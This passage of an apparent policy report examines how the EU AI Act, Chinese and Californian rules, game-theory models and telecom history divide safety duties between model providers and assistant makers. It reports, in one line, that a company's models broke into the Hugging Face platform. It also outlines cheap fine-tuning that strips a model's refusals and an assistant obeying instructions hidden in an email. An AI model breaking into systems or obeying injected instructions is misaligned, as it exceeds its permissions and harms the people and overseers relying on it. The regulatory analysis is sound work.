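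Under the Code, signatories also give the AI Office any written specification of how the model should behave, including which instructions it prioritizes and which subjects it refuses. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples. Assistant makers benefit more directly from another commitment, under which signatories normally answer their requests for further information within 14 days.

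The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that don't sign are to report how else they intend to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### Changing a product or putting it to a high-risk use

The Act's heaviest duties for finished products apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for loans. A travel assistant is not high-risk, but a customer could make it high-risk by using it for one of these purposes.

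Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of that system. If a staffing agency in Brussels started using Instinct to rank job applicants, the agency would take on the duties of risk management, record-keeping and testing, and Spear Street would no longer be the provider of that particular system. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own brand.

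*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, strengthened the agency's right to help from Spear Street. Spear Street would have to hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the agency technical access for testing. But it would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn Instinct into a high-risk system. Most assistant makers will probably add that restriction to their terms, because it is easy to do. An agency that ignored the restriction would have more duties than the other parties, with less information to help it meet them.

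Separately, the model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a company that publishes weights could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them.

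### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

An assistant maker that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indicator of such a change if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

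If the assistant maker doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit usually has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties for such models.

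The indicator works badly for refusals. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the line is at 10²⁵. A company fine-tunes it on 10,000 conversations that reward it for never declining a request. Each conversation is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), which makes 10 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

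6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than a millionth of the threshold, yet the model might now help with requests it used to refuse. Experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that this damage can even be accidental.

The Commission could still rely on its underlying test and argue that removing refusals significantly changes systemic risk. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But in practice a start-up will use the numerical threshold, which the Commission concedes few modifications currently reach.

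If the assistant maker is not responsible for the modified model, the original provider may be. The Commission defends the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including low-compute fine-tuning that removes refusals. The Commission also regards control of the weights as an important sign of who made the modification, so it may treat fine-tuning hosted by the provider as the provider's own modification. A provider that has published the weights cannot prevent such fine-tuning, even if it anticipates it.

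The one-third test may not be needed to decide who is the provider of Siri's models. If Apple trained its own models and used Gemini's answers only as training material, Apple developed those models and is their provider, however much computation the training took. A company is also the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and markets it, which may cover the largest model Apple built with Google. The test would be decisive only if Apple retrained a model that Google supplied, and applying it would require figures that neither company has published.

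### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the duties of model providers in place and added a new prohibition.

| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform downstream providers (Article 53) | Model provider | In force, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
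| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Assistant maker | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, sound and images (Article 50) | Assistant maker | In force; systems already on the market in August had until 2 December |
| Prevent sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Assistant maker; deployers must not use a system to make them | In force since 2 December 2026 |
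| High-risk duties, including Article 25 | Mainly the high-risk system's provider, with help from its suppliers | Not until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The extra time for older models covers GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which was Kumma's default model. OpenAI therefore has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the Act.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

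National authorities, which supervise most assistants, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### Different supervisors for competing assistants

The AI Office directly supervises an assistant when the same company develops both the assistant and its model. The old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* shows that the Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where the assistant and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some uses in law enforcement and finance.

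The AI Office would therefore normally supervise Dots and Muse. A national authority would supervise Instinct, while the AI Office would supervise the company that supplied its model. Siri's supervisor would be the AI Office if its underlying models count as Apple's, or a national authority if they count as Google's.

This arrangement suits integrated companies, because one office can examine the whole product. That office can order the company to give it access to the assistant and to keep any data needed for an investigation. By contrast, if Instinct follows instructions hidden in an email, the national authority can inspect Spear Street's software but may need the AI Office to find out why the model followed them. For high-risk systems, the Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the model that the authority cannot obtain itself, but the Act provides no equivalent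 procedure for an ordinary assistant.

Downstream providers can also complain to the AI Office about a model provider, through a channel that 高 describes as covering failures in areas such as technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. A complaint must set out the facts and the rule the provider allegedly broke. Spear Street could complain if a supplier refused to explain its model's limitations. A complaint would be little help if a supplier that sells a rival assistant added a clumsy filter or suspended Instinct without good reason, because Articles 53 and 55 don't guarantee access to a model or equal treatment. An assistant maker may also hesitate to complain about a company that can cut it off.

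### Refusals, monitoring and values under the Act

The Act divides responsibility for refusals by subject. The model provider is responsible for systemic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The assistant maker is responsible for preventing the sexual images covered by the ban that took effect on 2 December. An assistant that can foreseeably produce these images may stay on the market only if its maker has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including "refusal training", filters and ways of detecting abuse. A company that rents a model usually cannot do the refusal training itself, so it has to choose a supplier that has done it well and add its own filters in case the model fails.

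The Act doesn't clearly assign responsibility for most other refusals. The new ban probably wouldn't have covered Kumma's sexual role play, because EU law defines child sexual abuse material largely in terms of images and live performances, and the toy bear produced only speech. The Act also has no specific rule requiring a companion app to give a suicidal user a crisis line number. AI in toys can count as high-risk, but that depends partly on whether the toy needs outside certification, and the high-risk rules for toys don't start until August 2028.

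The Act leaves a larger gap in monitoring. Providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, but often only the assistant maker knows what happened to the user. The Act requires assistant makers to report incidents only if their systems are high-risk. If a user of an ordinary companion app died after a conversation with it, the app's maker would have no duty under the Act to tell the model provider or the authorities. The new ban requires assistant makers to correct misuse they observe or hear about, but only for the images it covers.

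Authorities may be late to learn even of a model provider's own incidents. After OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Value specification is the duty with the least clear owner. The Act sets some limits, such as bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It also requires that if Instinct rings a restaurant in Lyon, the person who answers learns at the start of the call that the caller is an AI, even though that person is not Instinct's customer. But neither company has to decide in writing whose interests the assistant serves. Spear Street could let airline commissions influence its recommendations without breaking any specific rule in the Act, though consumer law might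 forbid it.

Reed and colleagues, legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London whose project Microsoft funded, call the wider problem "accountability fragmentation". They say the company that finally uses an AI system, such as a bank, may not know the system's risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because a supplier does not realise it has created a risk, or because the risk appears only when different companies' parts work together. They would keep the final company primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

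They go too far in calling it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one company responsible for the whole result. Their own account of data protection law shows regulators holding one organisation responsible. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected that defence. Making one organisation responsible gives regulators someone to pursue, but it doesn't give that organisation the knowledge to prevent the harm. Their case for making suppliers share what they know is therefore stronger, and the Act requires too little of that sharing for ordinary assistants.

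Reed and colleagues also find that regulation, like liability for aiding and abetting, can reward ignorance. This is a reason to require some monitoring rather than leave it to the more careful company.

### China and California

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer these services to the public responsible for the content the services generate. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. An assistant maker that rents its model may not be able to retrain it. But the Measures also treat a company that supplies a service through an API as a provider, so the model's supplier can have duties too.

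In China, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator allows a simpler local registration for an assistant that calls an already filed model through an API, but the assistant's maker must display the model's name and filing number. Such a rule would have helped show which model Alilo's toy rabbit really used. The system also serves censorship, since the Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the state thereby decides some of the values an assistant must follow.

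California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers only companion chatbots and puts its duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. As enacted, the law requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm before its chatbot can talk to users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

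A company that only supplies the model has none of these duties. But the maker of an AI companion could no longer lawfully instruct the model never to mention crisis services, or delete their phone number from the model's reply. The maker would have to make sure the user received the referral, even if the model failed to provide one.

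## A formal model of regulating only the assistant maker

A law that regulates only the maker of a companion chatbot, such as California's SB 243, can also change what the model provider does. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modeled this effect using game theory, the mathematics of how parties with different interests respond to one another. They found that a weak safety requirement on the assistant maker alone can make a product less safe than having no requirement, because the model provider responds by doing less to make it safe.

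The paper compares the provider's safety work to a base camp from which the assistant maker climbs higher. If the law fixes the level of safety the assistant maker must reach, the provider can do less of the work itself and leave more to its customer.

### The two payoffs

The simplest version of the game comes from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's 2025 preprint of the paper and deals only with safety. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. The provider then chooses how safe to make its model, a level written here as x. The assistant maker sees x and either raises the product to a final level y or drops out, in which case neither company earns anything. Revenue rises with y, and the companies share it:

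Provider's payoff = s × r × y − c₀ × x²

Assistant maker's payoff = (1 − s) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

Here s is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the cost terms are squared, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The assistant maker pays only for the safety it adds.

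In the preprint's example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The assistant maker moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Each extra unit of safety earns it ½, and the marginal cost is 2(y − x). The two are equal when it has added 0.25, so it adds that amount whatever the provider has done.

The provider can predict this, so it knows that y will be x + 0.25. An extra unit of safety also earns the provider ½ and costs it 2x, so it stops at x = 0.25. Final safety is 0.50. Each company earns half of that, or 0.25, and spends 0.25² on safety, which leaves it with 0.1875.

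### Why a floor of 0.49 backfires

Now suppose the regulator requires the assistant maker to reach 0.49. The product already reaches 0.50, so if the provider keeps investing 0.25, nothing changes and the provider still earns 0.1875.

But the provider now does better by investing nothing. The assistant maker would prefer to add only 0.25, but the law requires it to reach 0.49 or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 costs it 0.49², or 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays and makes a profit of 0.0049. The provider collects 0.245 at no cost. The floor therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, raises the provider's payoff by almost a third and cuts the assistant maker's by 97%.

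Other floors reduce safety by more than 0.01. A provider that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. The assistant maker can do all the work itself as long as the floor is no higher than 0.5. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. Floors below 0.375 have no effect.

These figures are for a revenue split fixed at one half. In the preprint's proof, however, the companies renegotiate the split once they know about the floor and choose the one that maximises their combined payoff. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, and the assistant maker earns nothing. Safety still ends at 0.49, so bargaining over the split doesn't solve the problem.

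Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some floor that backfires, provided each company gets some of the revenue. The published version adds a second quality, performance, and the result still holds whenever the companies would invest in both qualities without any rules. A floor that applies only to the provider doesn't backfire. Laufer and colleagues caution that the range of floors that backfire can be narrow, and that they have not fitted the game to any real regulation.

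The width of the range of floors that backfire depends on the provider's share. With a share of 5% and the other numbers unchanged, the provider would invest only 0.025 without any rules. It would therefore have little safety investment to withdraw, and only floors between 0.4875 and 0.5 would backfire. The result matters most where the provider does a large part of the safety work and takes a large part of the revenue.

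### Floors for both companies

The preprint's remedy is to set floors of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the assistant maker. The table compares this remedy with other rules, using the same formulas and an equal split.

| Rule | Provider reaches | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Assistant maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the assistant maker only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
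| 1 for the assistant maker only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the assistant maker | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With both floors, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. That seems odd, because the companies could have chosen these safety levels on their own.

But neither can trust the other to do so. Suppose they agree informally that the provider will reach 0.5 and the assistant maker will take the product to 1. Once the provider has done its part, the assistant maker earns more by adding only its usual 0.25. It gets 0.3125 instead of 0.25, while the provider gets only 0.125. The provider expects this and goes back to investing 0.25. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had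 cooperated. Regulation acts as a commitment device. It makes the assistant maker's promise believable, so the provider can keep its own without losing out. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

This happens because each company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. If a single company did both jobs, the same formulas would lead it to choose a final safety level of 1 without any rule. In this respect, a company like OpenAI, which keeps all the revenue from Dots, has an advantage in the game over an independent assistant maker that shares its revenue with a supplier. The two floors make separate companies behave as one company would.

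A better contract might achieve the same thing. With the floor at 0.49, a provider that invested 0.25 instead of nothing would spend 0.0625 and save its customer about 0.18. The assistant maker would pay extra for that if the contract could specify how safe the model had to be and the assistant maker could check. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that more complex contracts might do better than the simple revenue splits they study. OpenAI's 2025 business terms, by contrast, did not promise a service free of errors.

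A strict rule for the assistant maker alone also brings final safety to 1, as the table shows, but the provider takes all the profit. An assistant maker that earns nothing has no reason to stay in business. The game leaves out providers that sell their own assistants. Such a provider would also benefit from the assistant maker's exit, since some of that rival's customers would probably switch to its assistant. But it would have a reason not to supply a less safe model, because that would make its own assistant worse unless it kept a better version for itself.

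### What the result assumes

The game treats safety as a single number, so the assistant maker can make up any shortfall by spending more. In practice, one kind of safety work often cannot replace another. A travel start-up can add a confirmation step before each purchase, but it cannot remove virology knowledge from a model it rents. If a regulator set a single floor for the whole product's safety score, the start-up might meet it with better purchase checks even if the model became more willing to help with weapons, which is a more serious danger. A separate floor for each danger would prevent this and show which company had to act.

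The game assumes that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to notice safety and pay for it. Customers will notice if an assistant buys the wrong ticket, but parents who bought Kumma could not tell how the bear would talk after ten minutes on a bad subject. If customers pay nothing for some kind of safety, neither company invests in it without a rule, so a required minimum cannot reduce their investment. The concern that a rule will backfire is therefore weakest for hidden dangers, where the case for regulation is strongest. But the rule also no longer benefits both companies, so they would have less reason to welcome it.

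The companies in the game also obey the law, because the penalties for breaking it are strict. Weak enforcement could do more harm than the weak floor itself, because the floor of 0.49 gives the assistant maker a strong motive to cheat. If the provider has invested nothing, the assistant maker earns 0.0625 by secretly adding only its preferred 0.25, almost 13 times what it earns by complying. Final safety is then 0.25, half the level without regulation. This happens only if the provider wrongly expects its customer to comply, but a provider that cannot see inside its customers' products could easily make that mistake.

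In the formal model, the assistant maker also cannot lower the safety it inherits. Fine-tuning experiments, including those by Qi and colleagues, show that real companies can, even by accident. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's June 2025 revision of the preprint mentions this in a footnote and leaves it for later work. This possibility undermines the reassuring finding about rules for the provider alone. If a regulator approved a model that refuses dangerous requests and an assistant maker then fine-tuned the refusals away, only a check on the finished product would catch the loss.

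Finally, the worked example has one provider and one assistant maker, who cannot switch providers. A real assistant maker that had to meet a floor would save money by choosing a safer model, and public tests like Gray Swan's make such models easier to find, so competition between providers could reduce the free-riding. Variety among a provider's customers could also reduce it. If only toy makers faced a floor, a provider that cut back on safety would risk losing revenue from all its other customers. The published version includes an illustration with one provider and three assistant makers in different fields. The floor backfires for all three, but they all face the same floor. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition open.

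The game is far from a real law such as SB 243. Some apps already gave the crisis referrals that SB 243 requires, so the law could count as a weak floor. A provider could in theory respond by training its API models less carefully for crisis conversations. But OpenAI needs that training for ChatGPT and would save little by removing it from the models it sells to others. A provider without a consumer product would gain more from cutting back.

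The game's more general lesson is that a regulator should predict how the company it does not regulate will respond. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates should focus on what each company in the chain needs to contribute, rather than on which single company is best placed to prevent harm.

### Rules for companies that modify a model

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford start from the problem that the game leaves out. They study companies and individuals who modify someone else's foundation model. They exclude anyone who uses a model unchanged, but count prompting and added software as modifications, so their study covers most assistants.

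Besides weakening safeguards, such modifications can make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on improvements that require little computation, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so these changes would also fall below the European Commission's one-third threshold. Williams and colleagues concede that there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

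They consider three approaches:

- **Regulate the companies that modify models.** A law could require them to test the modified model for new dangers and report incidents. But there are a great many of them. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Small companies would find the rules hardest to bear, and a company that reaches a model only through an API may be unable to find or fix its faults.
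- **Make the original provider guard against modifications.** It could build in stronger safeguards or limit what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but no provider can foresee every modification. If the safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the company that got round them.
- **Pass no new rules.** Governments could issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing law on compensation for harm applies. This burdens companies least, but it may not prevent enough harm.

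Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both providers and the companies that modify models. They also recommend that any law regulating providers include some duty to guard against modifications. They would regulate the modifying companies directly only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They expect the duties on providers to be necessary, but say only that direct rules for modifying companies "may also be warranted".

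The game partly supports this order, since a floor for the provider alone does not backfire. But that result depends on leaving out the modifications that worry Williams and colleagues. If an assistant maker can undo a provider's work, starting with the provider is safe only if the provider can prevent the damage or the regulator also checks the finished product. Providers often cannot prevent it when a model's weights can be downloaded, so the case for direct rules is stronger for those models.

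Making providers guard against modifications has another drawback when they compete with their customers. Williams and colleagues worry that providers might become too restrictive, mainly because this would hold back innovation. A provider that sells its own assistant could also ban fine-tuning that would improve a rival's assistant and describe the ban as compliance. A regulator could limit this by requiring the provider to state the danger each restriction addresses and to apply the same restriction to its own assistant.

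### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

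The experts rated seven groups on a scale from 1, not at all responsible, to 5, primarily responsible. For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are", and compared model developers to social media platforms that spread false information.

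These ratings are evidence against a law that puts every duty on the assistant maker, but the maker still bears some responsibility under them. A high score for one group did not lower another group's score, and the experts gave companies that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that model developers and governments should keep the main responsibility while others add layers of protection. They warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can happen that nobody takes it. In the game, the provider exploits a milder version of this problem by relying on somebody else to finish the work.

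The panel is a better guide to opinion among AI risk specialists than to opinion in general. Some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The experts agreed most on who was primarily responsible and less on the middle ratings, where a division of work between two companies would need the most detail. Saeri and colleagues think much of the disagreement about responsibility is over values, so more data would not settle it.

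The questions were also broader than a choice between a provider and an assistant maker. The 24 risks include weapons, inequality and environmental harm, and an assistant maker can do little about most of them. An assistant maker might count as a specialised developer, a deployer or both, and the experts rated those groups separately. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

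Their definition of responsibility combined a group's ability to deal with a risk, its obligation to lead the effort, and the extent to which it causes the harm. The experts gave one rating for all three. If an expert gave model developers a 5 for people's overreliance on AI, the reason might be that developers have the skills to reduce it, that they ought to act first, or that their models encourage it. A legislator would need to know which, because skill would justify making developers help their customers, while causing the harm would be a reason to make them pay compensation.

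## Telephone equipment and network safety as a reason to exclude rivals

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) argued that it had to control everything attached to the telephone network because it was responsible for the network. AT&T ran the long-distance network and provided local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones, according to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. It also made telephones and rented them to customers, so a rule that protected the network also protected its equipment business. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, took thirty years to separate the two kinds of protection, from a complaint in 1948 to its final rules in 1978.

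### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

From 1911, AT&T's tariff, its published terms of service, barred customers from attaching any equipment the company had not supplied. Customers who disobeyed could lose their service. The website History of Computer Communications reports that AT&T's companies applied the ban even to plastic covers on phone booth directories.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 went into use. The FCC took seven years to decide the maker's complaint against AT&T, then sided with AT&T. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network, but called its effect on calls a "public detriment" because when a speaker pressed it to the face for full privacy, the person on the other end heard a somewhat distorted voice that was up to 13 decibels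 quieter.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that decision. Only the two people on the call heard the difference, and a caller could get much the same sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not forbid. The court held that subscribers could reasonably use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The court also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a rival needed the FCC's permission first.

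The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that caused no harm. AT&T's revised tariff still banned direct electrical connections and anything that linked its lines to another communications system.

The second ban covered the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. A radio operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device carried the voices between the two systems without a wire connecting them. Thomas Carter invented it, and his company made about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

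AT&T told the FCC that it needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part of the system. It argued that outside equipment would divide responsibility for making the parts work together, and that the makers of this equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence for either claim. It objected that AT&T's tariff banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, while AT&T approved its own connecting equipment. AT&T could not excuse itself by saying it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, because it had banned the device without regard to its effects.

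The FCC struck down the ban but left AT&T free to stop devices that actually caused harm and to set reasonable technical standards. If AT&T improved the network and revised its standards, owners of outside devices would have to adapt them or stop using them.

### The protective device that rivals' customers had to rent

AT&T replaced the ban with conditions. From January 1969, customers who wanted to wire another company's equipment directly to the network had to use a "connecting arrangement", a device that AT&T supplied and maintained at the customer's expense. With a few exceptions, AT&T also insisted on supplying any equipment that sent dialling or other control signals, including the ordinary telephone. In the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the majority let these terms take effect without approving them. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to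 an electricity company that insisted on a monopoly on toasters.

Connecting outside equipment could be dangerous, though. The FCC commissioned a study from a panel that included engineers from AT&T and from companies such as Xerox. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. A technical chapter, the National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, explains why. Telephone workers handled cables with their bare hands, and one cable could hold 2,700 pairs of wires. A faulty device that put mains voltage on a line could kill a repair worker. Long-distance equipment also carried many calls at once, so one overly strong signal could add noise to other people's calls. Owners of data terminals had a motive to send such signals, because more power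 reduced errors in their own data.

The panel could calculate a limit on signal strength. The long-distance equipment worked best when the average load on each channel was about 0.025 milliwatts. Since the channels were not all busy at once, and the two people on a call rarely talk at the same time, each user could send about twice that, or 0.05 milliwatts. The signal usually lost one decibel between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured the load, so the limit at the exchange was slightly higher, at about 0.063 milliwatts averaged over any three seconds.

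AT&T's device was one way to protect the network. The panel found that a properly enforced programme for certifying equipment, installation and maintenance could also protect it, and that choosing between the two methods raised economic questions outside its study.

AT&T kept its protective device and publicly opposed certification in 1973. The device cost about $6 a month, while AT&T rented out a home telephone for about $1.25. Litton, which sold business telephone systems, left the market in early 1974 and sued. Its evidence included a 1968 report by an AT&T task force that called such devices a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. Litton also pointed to two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The one that leased its switchboard from AT&T needed no device, but the one that bought directly from the manufacturer did.

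AT&T replied that it would have exposed itself to antitrust claims by testing rivals' equipment, that several state regulators supported the device, and that Litton had failed because of weak products and a bribery scandal. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. It awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the Second Circuit upheld the award.

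### How Part 68 worked

The FCC adopted a registration system in 1975, called Part 68 after its place in the federal regulations. It covered business systems starting in 1976, but they needed built-in protective circuits until 1978. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the rules in court and lost.

The system started from a closed list of harms. The FCC's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1999), a later edition of the rules, defines harm as electrical hazards to telephone company staff, damage to the company's equipment, malfunction of its billing equipment, and worse service for anyone except the device's user and the other person on the call. That exception follows the Hush-A-Phone ruling and means that a telephone that only made its owner hard to understand did not count as harmful.

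| Harm | How a device could cause it | What Part 68 limited |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to telephone workers | A fault puts mains voltage on the line | Voltage and leakage current |
| Damage to network equipment | The same fault reaches the exchange | Voltage and leakage current |
| Billing errors | The network mistakes the device's signals for its own control signals | Signal power and the device's behaviour during billing |
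| Worse service for others | Strong signals or a badly balanced line interfere with other calls | Signal power and electrical balance |

An engineer could measure each limit. Under the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations*, for example, a device could not put more than 70 volts on the line for more than a second, apart from control signals. This applied even if the device failed in any conceivable way during handling, operation or repair.

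Manufacturers registered models rather than individual telephones. Telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements, as the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) explains, so AT&T could no longer exempt itself. Customers could still attach an unregistered device through the telephone company's protective equipment. Devices already in use could stay connected for as long as they lasted, unless someone modified them.

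Part 68 made manufacturers responsible for designing, testing and labelling equipment that met the limits. The telephone company remained responsible for its network up to a demarcation point, normally within 12 inches of where the wire entered a single home. AT&T could no longer refuse a registered device in advance, but a telephone company could temporarily disconnect a device that was causing harm or was about to. It had to warn the customer first where practicable, offer a chance to fix the fault, and explain how to complain to the FCC.

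### Whether competition grew and the harm occurred

Competition increased before Part 68 existed. David Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* reports that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, even though AT&T's protective-device rule was in force for most of the last four years of that period. So some rivals could enter the market under the rule, but competition in home telephones was almost impossible because the protective device cost more than AT&T's telephone.

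Opening the market probably helped the fax machine, answering machine and modem to spread, but Lawrence goes too far in crediting it with such inventions, since the FCC's 1968 order on the new tariffs already discussed modems. Lawrence also notes that AT&T's former local companies bought 92% of their equipment from its manufacturing arm in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The court-approved breakup that separated them from AT&T explains that drop better than Part 68 does. Part 68 gave rivals access to the telephone socket, but they had no general right to rent the local lines until 1996.

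AT&T presented its best evidence of harm in 1973, when it told the FCC that ordinary telephone lines with customers' own equipment produced over 25% more trouble reports than lines with only AT&T's. It also said that 8.5% of customers with their own data equipment on private lines exceeded the signal limits. Trouble reports don't show what caused the trouble, and AT&T officials later conceded that the studies did not "prove anything". The 8.5% figure is more persuasive, but it supports enforcing signal limits, which Part 68 did without requiring customers to rent AT&T's device.

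State regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had harmed service. The FCC reviewed the data and found that the data could not show "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications. The Second Circuit noted that nobody had proved actual harm from competitors' equipment, either to the FCC or at the Litton trial.

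This doesn't rule out harm. A wrong number or a burst of noise is hard to trace, and experience with equipment connected through the protective device is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. But many customers had long used other companies' equipment without the device. The FCC was also still relying on registration in 1999, which would be surprising if registration had damaged the network as AT&T predicted.

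### Lawrence's comparison with generative AI

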